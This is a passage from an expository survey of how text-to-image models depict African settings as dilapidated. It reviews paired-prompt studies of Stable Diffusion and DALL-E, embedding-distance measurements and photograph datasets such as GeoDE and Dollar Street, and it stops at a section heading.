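# Place Names in Image-Generation Prompts and the Depiction of African Settings as Run-Down

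## How an image model fills in what a prompt leaves out

A text-to-image model is a program that draws a picture from a written description, the prompt. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's model DALL-E the prompt "An African man standing next to a house", then replaced "African" with "American". The house beside the African man was simpler and more worn. Neither prompt mentions the building's size, age or condition, so the model supplied those details, and they changed when one word of the prompt did.

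Researchers have since tried to measure how regularly this happens, how strongly, and with which models and place names. Two harder questions are where the association comes from and whether the pictures exaggerate how run-down real African streets and houses are. Dilapidation here means visible disrepair, such as a cracked wall or a rusted car, while poverty means a lack of wealth. A picture can show one without the other, since a poor family may live in a small, freshly painted house and a mansion may fall into ruin. The surroundings are everything in the picture that the prompt did not specify, including the state of the buildings.

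### From captions to a picture

Text-to-image models learn from very large collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. *Navigating Cultural Chasms* (Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical design as a text encoder, which processes the prompt, and an image generator, which produces a picture to match.

The encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Ferreira (2024), in *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, explains that the software splits the text into words or pieces of words, each with its own list of numbers learned in training. It then combines these lists into one for the whole phrase, giving more weight to the pieces that matter more in that context. Phrases with similar meanings end up with similar numbers. But because the numbers come from how people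 have used the words, they also reflect what often appeared alongside a word, even if it isn't part of the word's meaning.

Stable Diffusion, a widely studied model with openly published components, relied in its early versions on an encoder called CLIP. CLIP gives embeddings to pictures as well as texts, in one shared space, so that a photograph of a brick house should lie close to the words "a brick house". The usual measure of how far apart two embeddings $a$ and $b$ lie is the cosine distance,

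$$1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 0 when the two point the same way and grows as the angle between them widens.

Researchers also use CLIP to compare finished pictures, but these comparisons call for some caution because CLIP may share the associations being studied. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) offers some evidence that it does. When the prompt named a country, CLIP and two other scoring models rated pictures of people in traditional dress as a better match. Without the country name, this preference weakened or reversed.

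The picture itself begins as random noise. During training, the software takes a real image $z_0$ (usually in compressed form) and mixes it with noise $\varepsilon$:

$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon.$$

The mixture contains more noise as the step number $t$ increases. A neural network learns to predict the noise from the mixture, the step number and the embedding of the caption. To generate an image, the program works in reverse, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates which part of the current mixture is noise, given the prompt, and the program removes some of it. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) examines a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 that uses 28 such steps, all guided by the embedding of the prompt.

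### What a short prompt leaves open

The prompt "A man standing next to a house" specifies a man, a house and roughly where they are. It leaves open the road, the walls, the roof, the man's clothes and the light. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) gives the example of a man counting money in a car. The banknotes, the licence plate design and the side the steering wheel is on all depend on the country, but the description specifies none of them.

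A picture of a wall has to show it in some colour and condition, though a writer can leave both out. An ordinary image model also has no way to return a blank. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that Midjourney, a commercial image generator, still produced a picture when the prompt contained terms unknown to it, and that unrelated prompts of this kind often produced much the same picture.

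On Ferreira's account, the system fills the gap with its estimate of the most likely way to complete the prompt. That estimate depends on which pictures went with the words in training. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) looked at captions in Re-LAION, a cleaned edition of the dataset behind Stable Diffusion, and found that 37.1% of the English captions about houses and 83.0% of those about kitchens named no place. Such captions teach a model what a kitchen looks like in general, wherever the photographs come from. When a caption includes "Nigeria", the model also learns what goes with that word, which depends on which Nigerian scenes people chose to photograph, label and put online. Hutchinson and colleagues warned early on that filling in unstated details this way risks perpetuating stereotypes.

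An image model seems to settle some details earlier than others. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to read the internal activity of Stable Diffusion 3.5 partway through generating an image and answer questions about the finished picture. Some questions were about details the prompt left out, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt was only "capital letter a". Between step 6 and step 21, the answers improved relatively little for layout, lighting and viewpoint, which suggests that the image model had largely fixed these early. They improved a good deal for textures, colours and clothing. If houses follow the same order, the kind of building and the space around it would be settled before the peeling paint. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment did not test place names. A wrong answer at step 6 may also mean only that the language model missed a detail that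 was already there.

### Kinds of geographic identifier

A geographic identifier is any word in a prompt that names a place or an origin. It can name a continent ("in Africa"), a country ("in Nigeria") or a city ("in Lagos"), or be an adjective such as "African" or "Ethiopian". Studies use all of these, sometimes as if they were interchangeable.

The choice of place name probably makes a difference. "Africa" gives the model one word for more than fifty countries. City names are more exact but can be ambiguous. Basu and colleagues point out that "Cambridge" may be in Britain or the United States and that "Buffalo" may be an animal. Even adjectives of the same kind can produce different results. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) reports a test in which the prompt asked for a man "and his fancy house". SDXL, the newest of the three Stable Diffusion versions compared, drew handsome houses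 for "Congolese" and "Zimbabwean" but still produced stereotyped pictures for "Ethiopian". This judgement rests on the authors' own inspection of the pictures, so it cannot support a ranking of countries, but it does show that a result for one country may not hold for its neighbours.

The grammatical form of a place name also matters. "In Ethiopia" sets the location of the whole scene, while "Ethiopian" can describe a person anywhere, such as an Ethiopian man standing next to a house in Toronto. For the adjective to change the house, the model has to extend an association with a kind of person to a kind of place, which brings in ideas of race and nationality. The adjective does affect how the person is shown. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview generated pictures of people of 206 nationalities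 in five everyday activities. Of the 2,060 pictures, 28.4% showed traditional dress, which in several cases was impractical for the activity. Sub-Saharan Africa was among the regions with a disproportionate share of the pictures showing traditional dress.

Bianchi and colleagues used "in Africa" in prompts for household objects, but used adjectives in prompts for men with their cars and houses. Because they did not try both forms on the same scene, their pictures cannot show how much of the effect comes from the person and how much from the place. The same problem arises when someone treats a study of "African man" prompts and a study of "in Africa" prompts as one body of evidence.

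A prompt can also point to a place without naming one. Ventura and colleagues requested the same things in ten languages, and in some prompts the only foreign element was a string of meaningless letters from another script. The more non-English material a prompt contained, the less reliably the picture matched the request. A poor picture from a non-English prompt may therefore reflect the model's limited ability in that language, even without any association with the place. In some products, a language model rewrites the prompt before the image is generated and can add stock imagery of its own. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) lists "alps", "chalet" and "snow" among the words tied to Switzerland.

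### Western defaults, sameness and disrepair

Discussions of geographic bias in image models often run together three findings that call for different evidence.

When a prompt names no place, as in "a photo of a kitchen", the default picture looks Western. Bianchi and colleagues had Stable Diffusion draw everyday objects from such prompts, and again with "in North America", "in Asia" and "in Africa" added. They averaged the CLIP embeddings of the pictures for each continent and used cosine distance to find the average closest to each default picture. For kitchens, the North American average was closest in 96% of cases. Europe was not among the choices, so "Western" is a safer description than "American". *Image-Perfect Imperfections* describes the same North American look for everyday objects in three successive versions of Stable Diffusion. These results don't show how a model draws an African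 kitchen when asked for one, since a model with a Western default could still draw a spotless kitchen in Accra.

A model's pictures of a given place are also too much alike. Basu and colleagues generated 250 pictures for each pairing of a country with a common thing, using Stable Diffusion 1.3 and prompts of the form "photo of a house in" followed by the country. They then compared these with real pictures from the training collection. Precision, the share of generated pictures that fall close to real ones, was moderate to high, but recall, the share of real pictures that fall close to generated ones, was almost zero. The generated pictures looked plausible but covered very little of the variety that exists. The real pictures were on average 2.7 times as diverse, though part of that gap may arise because the generated ones were often close-ups. The pattern appeared across continents, not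 only in Africa, and it does not depend on places looking run-down, since a set of nearly identical villas would show it too.

The contrast between the two houses is an example of a third finding, that pictures of a place look poor or decayed. A lack of variety can contribute to this, because a model that keeps repeating one type of car will show a run-down car in every picture if that type is run-down. Basu and colleagues noticed that the generated cars for India looked old and dilapidated, although the real pictures showed all sorts of cars. The problem was much less pronounced for the United States.

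Ferreira links the stereotype to the default through what sociologists call marking. The dominant group is the unspoken norm and needs no label, while a label for any other group calls up whatever most sets that group apart. On this view, the word that moves a picture away from the Western default also brings in the stereotype. A place name can make a picture more run-down and still make it more recognisable. In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (2023), adding the country's name raised the average score for how well pictures represented the country by 1.44 points for DALL-E 2 and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion.

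The distinctions matter most when interpreting measurements. A large cosine distance between images generated from "a house" and "a house in Africa" could come from broken walls, or equally from red soil, a flat roof or a palm tree. Descriptive labels can also be hard to interpret. *Culture in Action* (2025) lists "township scenes" among the exaggerated elements in pictures of people eating in South Africa. A township is a kind of neighbourhood with a history of poverty and segregation, and readers cannot tell from the label alone whether the buildings in those pictures were falling down.

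### The models and their dates

Much of the best-known evidence on African settings comes from DALL-E models that OpenAI has withdrawn and from early versions of Stable Diffusion. OpenAI unveiled DALL-E in 2021 and opened it to the public in mid-2022, according to Itdaily's *OpenAI retires AI image model DALL-E*. Stable Diffusion appeared in 2022 and DALL-E 3 in 2023. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 12 May 2026 for the removal of DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 from its service for developers, and Notebookcheck confirmed the removal when it reported that DALL-E was also leaving ChatGPT. Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2* dates the successors gpt-image-1 to April 2025 and gpt-image-1.5 to December 2025. OpenAI released gpt-image-2 in April 2026, and eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* (2026) reported that it can search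 the web and plan a layout before it draws. OpenAI scheduled gpt-image-1.5 to close on 1 December 2026 and gpt-image-2 on 10 February 2027. Its current model, Images 2.6, dates from 4 November 2026, and *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that OpenAI's products generate 4 billion images a week. Google's current line is Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana*, built on its Gemini models. Stable Diffusion and the open versions of Black Forest Labs' FLUX models are still in use because anyone with a copy of the published files can run them. Researchers were testing FLUX models by November 2025.

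## Paired-prompt tests of Stable Diffusion and DALL-E

The prompts about an African man and an American man beside a house are paired prompts, meaning they are identical except for one word. Each picture starts from different random noise, so even two pictures from the same prompt will differ, and one shabby house means little. But if one prompt consistently produces shabbier houses than the other, the changed word must be the cause.

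Bianchi and colleagues used pairs like these for much of their study, which they posted in November 2022 and published in revised form in June 2023. The study includes one measured experiment on place names, which used household objects in Stable Diffusion, and a larger number of illustrated examples from Stable Diffusion and DALL-E. All of its evidence about dilapidation comes from the examples.

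### Kitchens, backyards and front doors

The objects came from a list of 117 kinds that earlier researchers had used to test object-recognition software. That software did poorly on pictures from low-income countries. For each object, Bianchi and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 100 pictures from a default prompt, such as "a photo of a front door", and 100 more from each of three versions ending "in North America", "in Asia" and "in Africa". They then checked which continent's average embedding was closest to each default picture. North America was closest for 100% of the backyards, 99% of the front doors and armchairs, and 96% of the kitchens.

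With 100 pictures, random variation would typically move a result of 96% by only a few percentage points. However, the test records only which continent's average was closest, not by how much. A door at a distance of 0.20 from the North American average and 0.21 from the African one would count the same as a door at 0.20 and 0.60. The test also doesn't measure the condition of the object pictured.

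The policy brief *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2023) slightly overstated the result by describing all the backyards and nearly all the other objects as "North American in style". The test could not establish this because it had no European pictures for comparison. *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes*, in Science News Explores, kept closer to the measurement, reporting that doors with no stated location were more similar to doors from North America than to doors from Asia or Africa.

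Bianchi and colleagues printed two random examples for each prompt and judged by eye that the ones for Africa differed most from the default and carried stereotypes of poverty. That judgment may well be right, but the percentages are not evidence for it.

### Men with their cars and houses

A second set of Stable Diffusion prompts was for a photo of a man of a given nationality "with his car". The car was shiny and new when the man was American, but broken and in bad condition when he was Ethiopian or Iraqi. Prompts for a man "with his house" gave a similar contrast. Even with no car or house in the prompt, "an Ethiopian man" often produced someone who looked malnourished, and "an Iraqi man" could produce a scene of war.

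The Iraqi car suggests that the model's association with disrepair extends beyond Africa. The model may draw shabby cars for any country whose name often appears in captions about poverty or conflict. Comparing only "African" and "American" prompts wouldn't show whether the association is specific to Africa.

As with the objects, Bianchi and colleagues showed two random examples per prompt and didn't count how many cars were broken. Two random pictures are only somewhat better evidence than two hand-picked ones. If half of all the pictures for a prompt showed a broken car, two random ones would both show it a quarter of the time, and at a rate of 22% they would do so about one time in twenty. Two matching examples therefore make a freak result unlikely, but they can't establish whether the fault is occasional or constant. Although the examples were random, the researchers chose the prompts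 and say they were looking for striking cases.

### Two men beside one house

OpenAI had added safeguards against bias to DALL-E in 2022, so it was less clear that the same prompts would produce the same kind of pictures. Bianchi and colleagues repeated the object prompts and saw a similar pattern. Pictures from prompts that named no place looked most like the North American ones, and adding "Africa" brought in signs of poverty. They gave sample pictures for DALL-E but no percentages, so the 96% figure for kitchens and the related figures apply only to Stable Diffusion.

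In two further pairs in the study's appendix, a family in Kenya looked poorer than a family in California, and a car in Ethiopia looked shabbier than a car in California. These prompts name a place but no nationality, so the shabby car does not depend on the prompt calling its owner Ethiopian. However, California is a rich and much-photographed state, so part of the contrast may come from what the model associates with it, and a poorer state such as Mississippi would have made a harder test.

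One prompt put both men in the same picture. Asked for "an African man and an American man standing next to a house", DALL-E drew an American-looking house that appeared to be in good condition. The model could evidently draw an African man beside a sound house. Bianchi and colleagues concluded that it seemed unable to disentangle race, nation and wealth. On their reading, it drew a good house because the prompt included an American, just as it had drawn a worn one when the prompt included only an African man.

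A more mundane possibility is that "American" affected the house as well as the man, because image models of that generation were bad at applying a word only to the thing it described. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) gave DALL-E 2 the prompt "a fish and a gold ingot" and got a golden fish in all 12 pictures. When they removed the word "gold", they got none in 12. Across six such pairs, the stray property appeared in 97.2% of the pictures, against 15.2% for the control prompts. *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models* (2023) calls the same fault "semantic leak" and includes cases where a word affects something the prompt never mentioned. In one, the "spiky" in "a spiky bowl" was applied to a plant.

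A leak would explain how the word "American" came to affect the house, but not why the house looked well kept. Unlike "gold", which makes a fish golden by definition, "American" doesn't imply fresh paint, so the model must still have linked the word to houses in good repair. But it would not need to have linked a man's nationality to his wealth. An association between the word "American" and a certain sort of house would be enough, which is a weaker claim than the one Bianchi and colleagues make.

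Another possible explanation is that the model, given two nationalities that suggest different settings, fell back on the house it draws when a prompt names no place, which looks North American anyway. "American" would then have had very little effect. Word order could also matter, since "American" is closer to "house" in the prompt. Or the image may have been due to chance, as there is no count of how often a house in good condition appeared.

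A few more prompts would help distinguish these explanations. Reversing the order of the two men would test the effect of position. Asking for "two men standing next to a house" would show what house the model draws when the prompt gives no nationality. Replacing the American with a Japanese or a Bolivian man would show whether any second nationality improves the house or only one from a rich country. Rassin and colleagues used this kind of control throughout, changing one word so that the suspected leak could not occur. They also remark that leaks rarely happen when the prompt is explicit, so another test would be to specify the kind of house and see whether its condition still depends on the men's nationalities.

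Early versions of Stable Diffusion would have been poorly suited to such an experiment. *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (2024) reports a test of gender stereotypes that used pictures of two people. An off-the-shelf Stable Diffusion model failed to draw most of the scenes, so the researchers used DALL-E 3 and generated 216 pictures for the part of the test on power at work. No one seems to have run a similar test with pictures of two men and a house.

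### Examples in place of rates

All the DALL-E examples that Bianchi and colleagues discuss appeared on the first page of results for their prompts, so an ordinary user could come across such pictures without a long search. The examples don't show how often DALL-E produces such pictures. A prompt that produced a worn-looking house on the first page might produce one in a third of all its pictures or in every one.

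The authors give three reasons for this choice. They argue that qualitative work suits a phenomenon that researchers have only begun to describe, as was the case with image models in 2022. They cite Dolf Zillmann's research on health and safety campaigns, which found that vivid examples of harm often do more than statistics to make people aware of a risk and willing to act on it. They also wanted to counterbalance the image generators' websites, which displayed pictures chosen for their beauty. They state that they did not set out to survey the models' strengths or measure every possible remedy.

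This is a fair defence of the method, and a single clear example is enough to show that a fault exists. But others have cited the examples as evidence of how common the fault is. Ferreira, summarising the study two years later, writes that prompts with the word "African" "often" resulted in poorer people and more dilapidated surroundings. No figure supports "often" for DALL-E, yet many readers will have met the finding as a similar claim about frequency.

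### Asking for a fancy house

If a model draws a worn house only because the prompt doesn't specify the house's condition, specifying it should fix the picture. Bianchi and colleagues tried this in Stable Diffusion with counter-stereotype modifiers, which are words added to counter the expected picture. When they asked for an African man "and his fancy house", the model drew a simple hut or a broken structure. Replacing "fancy house" with "mansion" made no difference. When they asked for "a wealthy African man and his house", the model put the man in a suit but didn't change the house.

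The fancy house and the mansion are stronger evidence of an association than the plain pairs, because the model got wrong something the prompt had specified. In the prompt that produced the suit, "wealthy" and "African" both describe the man. "Wealthy" changed his clothes, but the house still looked as it had for an African man. If words simply affected whatever was near them, "wealthy" should have improved the house a little. This is evidence against a leak being the whole explanation, at least in Stable Diffusion, where Rassin and colleagues thought leaks were less frequent than in DALL-E 2. However, the evidence is limited to a few pictures, since the study again illustrates each prompt with random examples and gives no success rate for any of the modifiers.

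A Google Image Search for "African man and his mansion" found a photograph of an African man in opulent African-style clothes in front of an ornate house, the kind of image Stable Diffusion had failed to generate. Bianchi and colleagues took this to show that the model falls short even of the standards of stock photography. The result shows that such photographs exist online, but a search engine needs only one page with matching words, while an image model learns from what is common. The photograph may have been missing from the training data, or present once among thousands of pictures of huts. The comparison therefore leaves open whether the model exaggerates what it was trained on or what African housing is really like.

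### Later versions of Stable Diffusion

In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Yixin Wu and colleagues asked whether these faults disappeared as Stable Diffusion improved. They compared version 1.5 (October 2022), version 2.1 (December 2022) and SDXL (July 2023). They used four plain prompts for an African man, alone or with his car, house or kitchen, and generated 50 pictures per prompt with each version, 600 in all.

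Wu and colleagues report that all 600 pictures, from all three versions, showed the same stereotypes of poverty in the people, objects and backgrounds, but they give no tally to support this strong claim. They looked for signs of poverty by eye, such as malnutrition, inadequate housing and poor clothing, without the checks they used for race and gender in another part of the study. There, two automatic classifiers labelled each picture, two people settled the disagreements, and the paper reports how often the classifiers agreed.

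These plain prompts are also not strictly pairs, because all four include the word "African" and none has an American counterpart. The test compares versions of the model, so it can show that a stereotype survived two updates. But it can't show how much of the shabbiness comes from the word "African", because a model that drew every man's kitchen as run-down would have given the same result.

In the modifier test, Wu and colleagues asked each version for 50 pictures of "an African and his fancy house". Versions 1.5 and 2.1 still depicted poverty, as version 1.4 had for Bianchi and colleagues. SDXL could produce well-dressed African men in front of sophisticated houses with local architectural features. It could also do this when "Congolese" or "Zimbabwean" replaced "African" in the prompt, but not when "Ethiopian" did.

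Wu and colleagues credit the partial success to a better text encoder and a larger image network, which grew from about 860 million parameters to 2.6 billion. This is plausible, since a more capable model should follow instructions better. But the training data also changed and remains undisclosed, so the improvement could equally come from new photographs. The improvement also did not carry over to Stable Cascade, a newer model in the same family, which produced stereotyped pictures when Wu and colleagues gave it the same "fancy house" prompt.

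No one had yet measured how much harder it is to get a picture that contradicts a stereotype than one that agrees with it. A model that fails to draw a fancy house may be bad at following instructions in general. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) account for this by writing prompts in sets of three, where one leaves a detail open, one requests the stereotyped version, and one requests the opposite. They tested Qwen-Image, a newer open model, on 1,831 such sets. In the sets where all three neutral pictures had shown the stereotype, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time and requests for the opposite 54%. In 31% of the pictures that should have shown the opposite, the model drew the stereotype. Stable Diffusion 3 had a similar gap, which also widened as the stereotyped default grew stronger.

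By this standard, the "fancy house" tests lack a third prompt, for an African man and his run-down house. The percentages do not apply to African houses, because most of the sets concern jobs, race or gender, and because Dai and colleagues kept only scenes where Qwen-Image had already leaned towards the stereotype. Still, they make it unlikely that better instruction-following has solved the problem Bianchi and colleagues found with "fancy" and "mansion".

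### What a stronger paired test needs

In a paired-prompt test, the researcher changes one word and keeps everything else fixed, so a consistent difference between the images must come from that word. With photographs from the web, researchers have to separate the effect of the country from the effects of the photographer, the caption and the purpose of the picture. The same reasoning applies to paired tests of closed products, as long as the company doesn't alter the prompt before it reaches the model.

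A weakness of paired prompts is that changing one word can change several things in the picture. "African" may shift a scene towards a village, and a village house may look more worn than a town house in any country. *GeoDiv* (2026) provides some evidence of this shift. Two versions of Stable Diffusion drew mostly rural houses for Nigeria, while FLUX.1 tended to draw suburban ones. Comparing a village in Nigeria with a village in Kansas, and Lagos with Chicago, would show how much of the disrepair comes from the rural setting. It would still not show which picture in each pair is more accurate.

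Numbers are the easiest thing to improve. Suppose that a share $p_1$ of the "African" pictures and a share $p_2$ of the "American" ones show disrepair, with $n$ pictures for each wording. The effect of the word is $p_1 - p_2$, and its margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

If the true shares are 60% and 30%, the margin of error on the difference is 13 percentage points with 100 pictures per wording and 19 points with 50. With 15 pictures it is 34 points, which is larger than the 30-point difference itself. Starting both prompts in a pair from the same random noise would also help, because the two pictures would share more apart from the changed word. *GeoDiv* uses the same starting noise when it compares different models on one prompt.

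For a fixed number of images, covering more countries leaves fewer images for each. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) describes a design with 16 countries, including Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt, and 480 prompts about people in everyday activities. Each prompt ran only twice, producing 60 pictures per country, which is enough for a rough national figure but far too few to draw conclusions about one activity in one country. In *ViSAGe*, Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) covered 135 nationalities, with 15 pictures of each from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

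A test needs several identifiers, since "Ethiopian" and "Congolese" gave different results in SDXL. A good test would use the same scene with the continent, a number of countries and some cities, in both the adjective form and the "in Ethiopia" form. It would compare these images with those from the default prompt, an "American" prompt and a prompt naming a poor country outside Africa. The results for the Iraqi man's car are the reason to include the last of these.

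Someone must then judge the pictures, preferably someone who does not expect a difference. Jha and colleagues had three annotators tick the attributes they saw in each picture, from a list that mixed known stereotypes of the nationality with an equal number of unrelated attributes. On average, the stereotyped attributes were three times as likely to appear as the unrelated ones, and for Nigerians they were 27 times as likely. The unrelated attributes give a baseline for how readily people tick boxes, which none of the studies of houses discussed here had. However, the ratio can be unreliable with 15 pictures. It was infinite for Togolese and Zimbabweans, as well as for Swedes and Danes, because annotators ticked none of the unrelated attributes. The pictures also showed people, so they provide little evidence about buildings.

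Dai and colleagues went further in one respect by hiding the prompt type from their raters. Twelve volunteers scored pictures from 100 of the sets in random order, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.65, which is decent but far from complete agreement. For African settings, hiding the prompt would only partly work, because a rater who sees red earth or a Black man can guess what the prompt said. Cropping the picture to the house would remove some of these clues.

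The raters would also need to know what to look for, which is where the early studies are vaguest. Bianchi and colleagues describe the fancy house as "a simple hut or broken structure", which joins two different things, since a hut can be in perfect repair. Wealth is also hard to score. Dai and colleagues checked which contrasts an automatic rater could read from a picture, and nationality and socioeconomic status were among the four kinds that failed. For socioeconomic status, the rater could recognise both the requested version and its opposite in at most 12% of cases, and it answered "neither" for more than 70% of the neutral pictures. Visible faults should be easier to agree on. A rater, human or automatic, can say whether a window is broken, the roof has a hole in it or the paint is peeling without deciding how rich the owner is.

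## How far images of African scenes lie from the default and from photographs

Counting broken windows requires someone to look at every picture. Software can instead turn the pictures into embeddings and measure how far apart they lie, which makes it practical to cover many countries with thousands of images. Researchers have compared generated pictures of a country with the same model's default pictures to find out how much adding the place name changes the images, and with photographs from the region to find out whether the change makes them more true to life.

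### Distance from the default picture

In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) gave DALL-E 2 and version 1 of Stable Diffusion prompts that combined an everyday situation with a country, such as "a library in Brazil". They used the two most populous countries on each continent except Antarctica, 12 in all, so Nigeria and Ethiopia stood for Africa. For each prompt they generated 250 pictures and averaged the CLIP embeddings:

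$$\bar e_c = \frac{1}{250}\sum_{i=1}^{250} e_{c,i}.$$

They then measured the distance between this average and the average $\bar e_0$ for the same situation with no country named. They don't give the formula, but it is probably cosine distance. Unlike the percentages from Bianchi and colleagues, these distances show how large the difference is.

When DALL-E 2 drew a shopping mall, the distance was 0.28 for Ethiopia and 0.26 for Nigeria, against 0.06 for the United States and 0.03 for Germany. Naming an African country therefore changed the mall several times as much as naming a rich Western one. China was closest of all, at 0.01, so "Western" is a loose description of this particular default. Some of the other results follow the same pattern and some don't:

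| Prompt | Model | Nigeria | Ethiopia | India | Australia | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping mall | DALL-E 2 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Shopping mall | Stable Diffusion | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Kitchen | DALL-E 2 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Kitchen | Stable Diffusion | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
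| Office | DALL-E 2 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Office | Stable Diffusion | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Village | DALL-E 2 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Village | Stable Diffusion | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The villages don't follow this pattern. In DALL-E 2, a village in Australia was further from the default than one in Nigeria, and in Stable Diffusion the Australian village was the furthest of all 12. A village can be far from the default without looking dilapidated, so these distances don't show that the models draw Australia as more run-down than Nigeria. DALL-E 2's default village was closest to its Russian one, at 0.03, and an Australian village could differ from that in its trees, light and roof shapes even if every building were in perfect repair.

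The main weakness of this method is that the distance cannot separate decay from other visible differences. Explaining a large distance requires checking the images for particular features. *GeoDiv*, for example, reports dirt or gravel roads in 77% of generated pictures of cars in Nigeria, and paved roads in 85% of those for the United States. Even a dirt road is not clear evidence of decay, because it may be well kept.

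A small distance can also be misleading. Stable Diffusion's images of malls in Nigeria and Ethiopia were both only 0.02 from the default, and no country in that row was above 0.04. The model may have learned that malls look alike everywhere, or "shopping mall" may have affected the images far more than the country's name did. If the word "Nigeria" had no effect on a model's images, the distance would be close to zero for every prompt, however badly the images fitted Nigeria.

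The two African countries also differ. Stable Diffusion's images of an office scored 0.05 for Nigeria and 0.34 for Ethiopia, a far larger gap than the one between Nigeria and Germany. Across all the situations, though, Nigeria, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea were most often the furthest from the default in both models. Papua New Guinea's inclusion suggests that this pattern applies to a number of rarely photographed countries, not only African ones.

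For "office in Ethiopia", Naik and Nushi printed sample pictures from both models beside results from a web image search. They judged that both models, unlike the search, showed a country in poor economic conditions. The samples suggest why the distances are large, which cannot be learned from the distances alone. But this judgement is their impression of a few pictures, and an image search will show better offices than are typical if many of its pictures come from companies and letting agents advertising space.

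All the prompts named the country with a noun. Naik and Nushi had considered adjectives such as "Ethiopian" and "American", but these produced pictures dominated by national flags. A flag would have increased the distance even if the office itself looked no different.

### Two collections of photographs

Comparing a model's image of an Ethiopian office with the default shows that the image is unusual, but checking whether it is wrong requires pictures of real places. Ordinary web photographs are a poor source because people tend to upload striking ones. Two collections avoid this problem by commissioning their photographs.

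The first is *GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a set of 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object, divided roughly evenly among Africa, the Americas, Europe, West Asia, East Asia and Southeast Asia. More than 4,500 paid contributors took the photographs with a phone app. They were told to take new, well-lit photographs without filters, with the object filling at least a quarter of the frame. The photographs are not especially tidy, since the stoves look more used than those in ImageNet, a standard collection of web pictures.

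Most of GeoDE's African photographs come from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. Contributors also needed a smartphone and an account with a company that pays for small online tasks, which probably excluded many of the poorest households.

Dollar Street leans the other way, since its photographers made a point of visiting poor and remote places. According to Gapminder's *Dollar Street*, a photographer spends a day in each home and photographs up to 135 objects, from toothbrushes to a favourite pair of shoes. Each picture is labelled with the family's income. Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues (2022) turned the project into a research collection of 38,479 images in *The Dollar Street Dataset*, which includes homes without internet access and incomes as low as $26.99 a month.

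GeoDE also gives a reason to be cautious about distances based on CLIP. When Ramaswamy and colleagues had CLIP name the objects in the photographs, it was right for 85.8% of those from Europe and 78.7% of those from Africa, its lowest score for any region. The gap was wider for fences, at over 88% for Europe and 60% for Africa. Since CLIP often fails to recognise African fences, it may also be unreliable at measuring how much one African street differs from another.

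### Measuring realism and variety

Hall, Ross and colleagues (2023) used both collections in *DIG In* to evaluate five image models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, two editions of version 2.1 and a paid model whose description matches DALL-E 2. They prompted each model with an object alone ("car") and with an object and a region ("car in Africa"). They also tested prompts naming an object and a country, for both collections with every model except the paid one, which they tested this way only in part. From GeoDE they took 27 kinds of object, with 180 photographs of each from every region, and generated the same number of images.

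They first used Inception v3, an older image-recognition network, to turn every picture, real or generated, into a list of numbers. They then drew a sphere $B(r)$ around each real photograph $r$, extending to one of its nearest neighbours among the other photographs. The spheres are small where many photographs are alike and large around unusual ones. Together they mark out the region that real pictures occupy.

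Realism, or precision, is the share of generated pictures that land inside at least one sphere. Diversity, or coverage, is the share of spheres that contain at least one generated picture. If $G$ is the set of generated pictures and $R$ the set of photographs, then

$$P = \frac{|\{g \in G : g \in B(r) \text{ for some } r \in R\}|}{|G|}, \qquad C = \frac{|\{r \in R : \text{some } g \in G \text{ lies in } B(r)\}|}{|R|}.$$

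Suppose the photographs show ten kinds of car equally often and a model draws only one kind, perfectly. Its precision would be 100% and its coverage about 10%. Basu and colleagues' recall score has a similar purpose to coverage, but it puts spheres around the generated pictures, so a few odd pictures can inflate it.

The third indicator, consistency, tests whether the requested object is in the picture. It is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and of the object's name. Hall and colleagues left the place name out of this comparison to limit the influence of CLIP's own associations. For each object they took the tenth-percentile score, because failures show up near the bottom of the range.

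### Africa, West Asia and Europe

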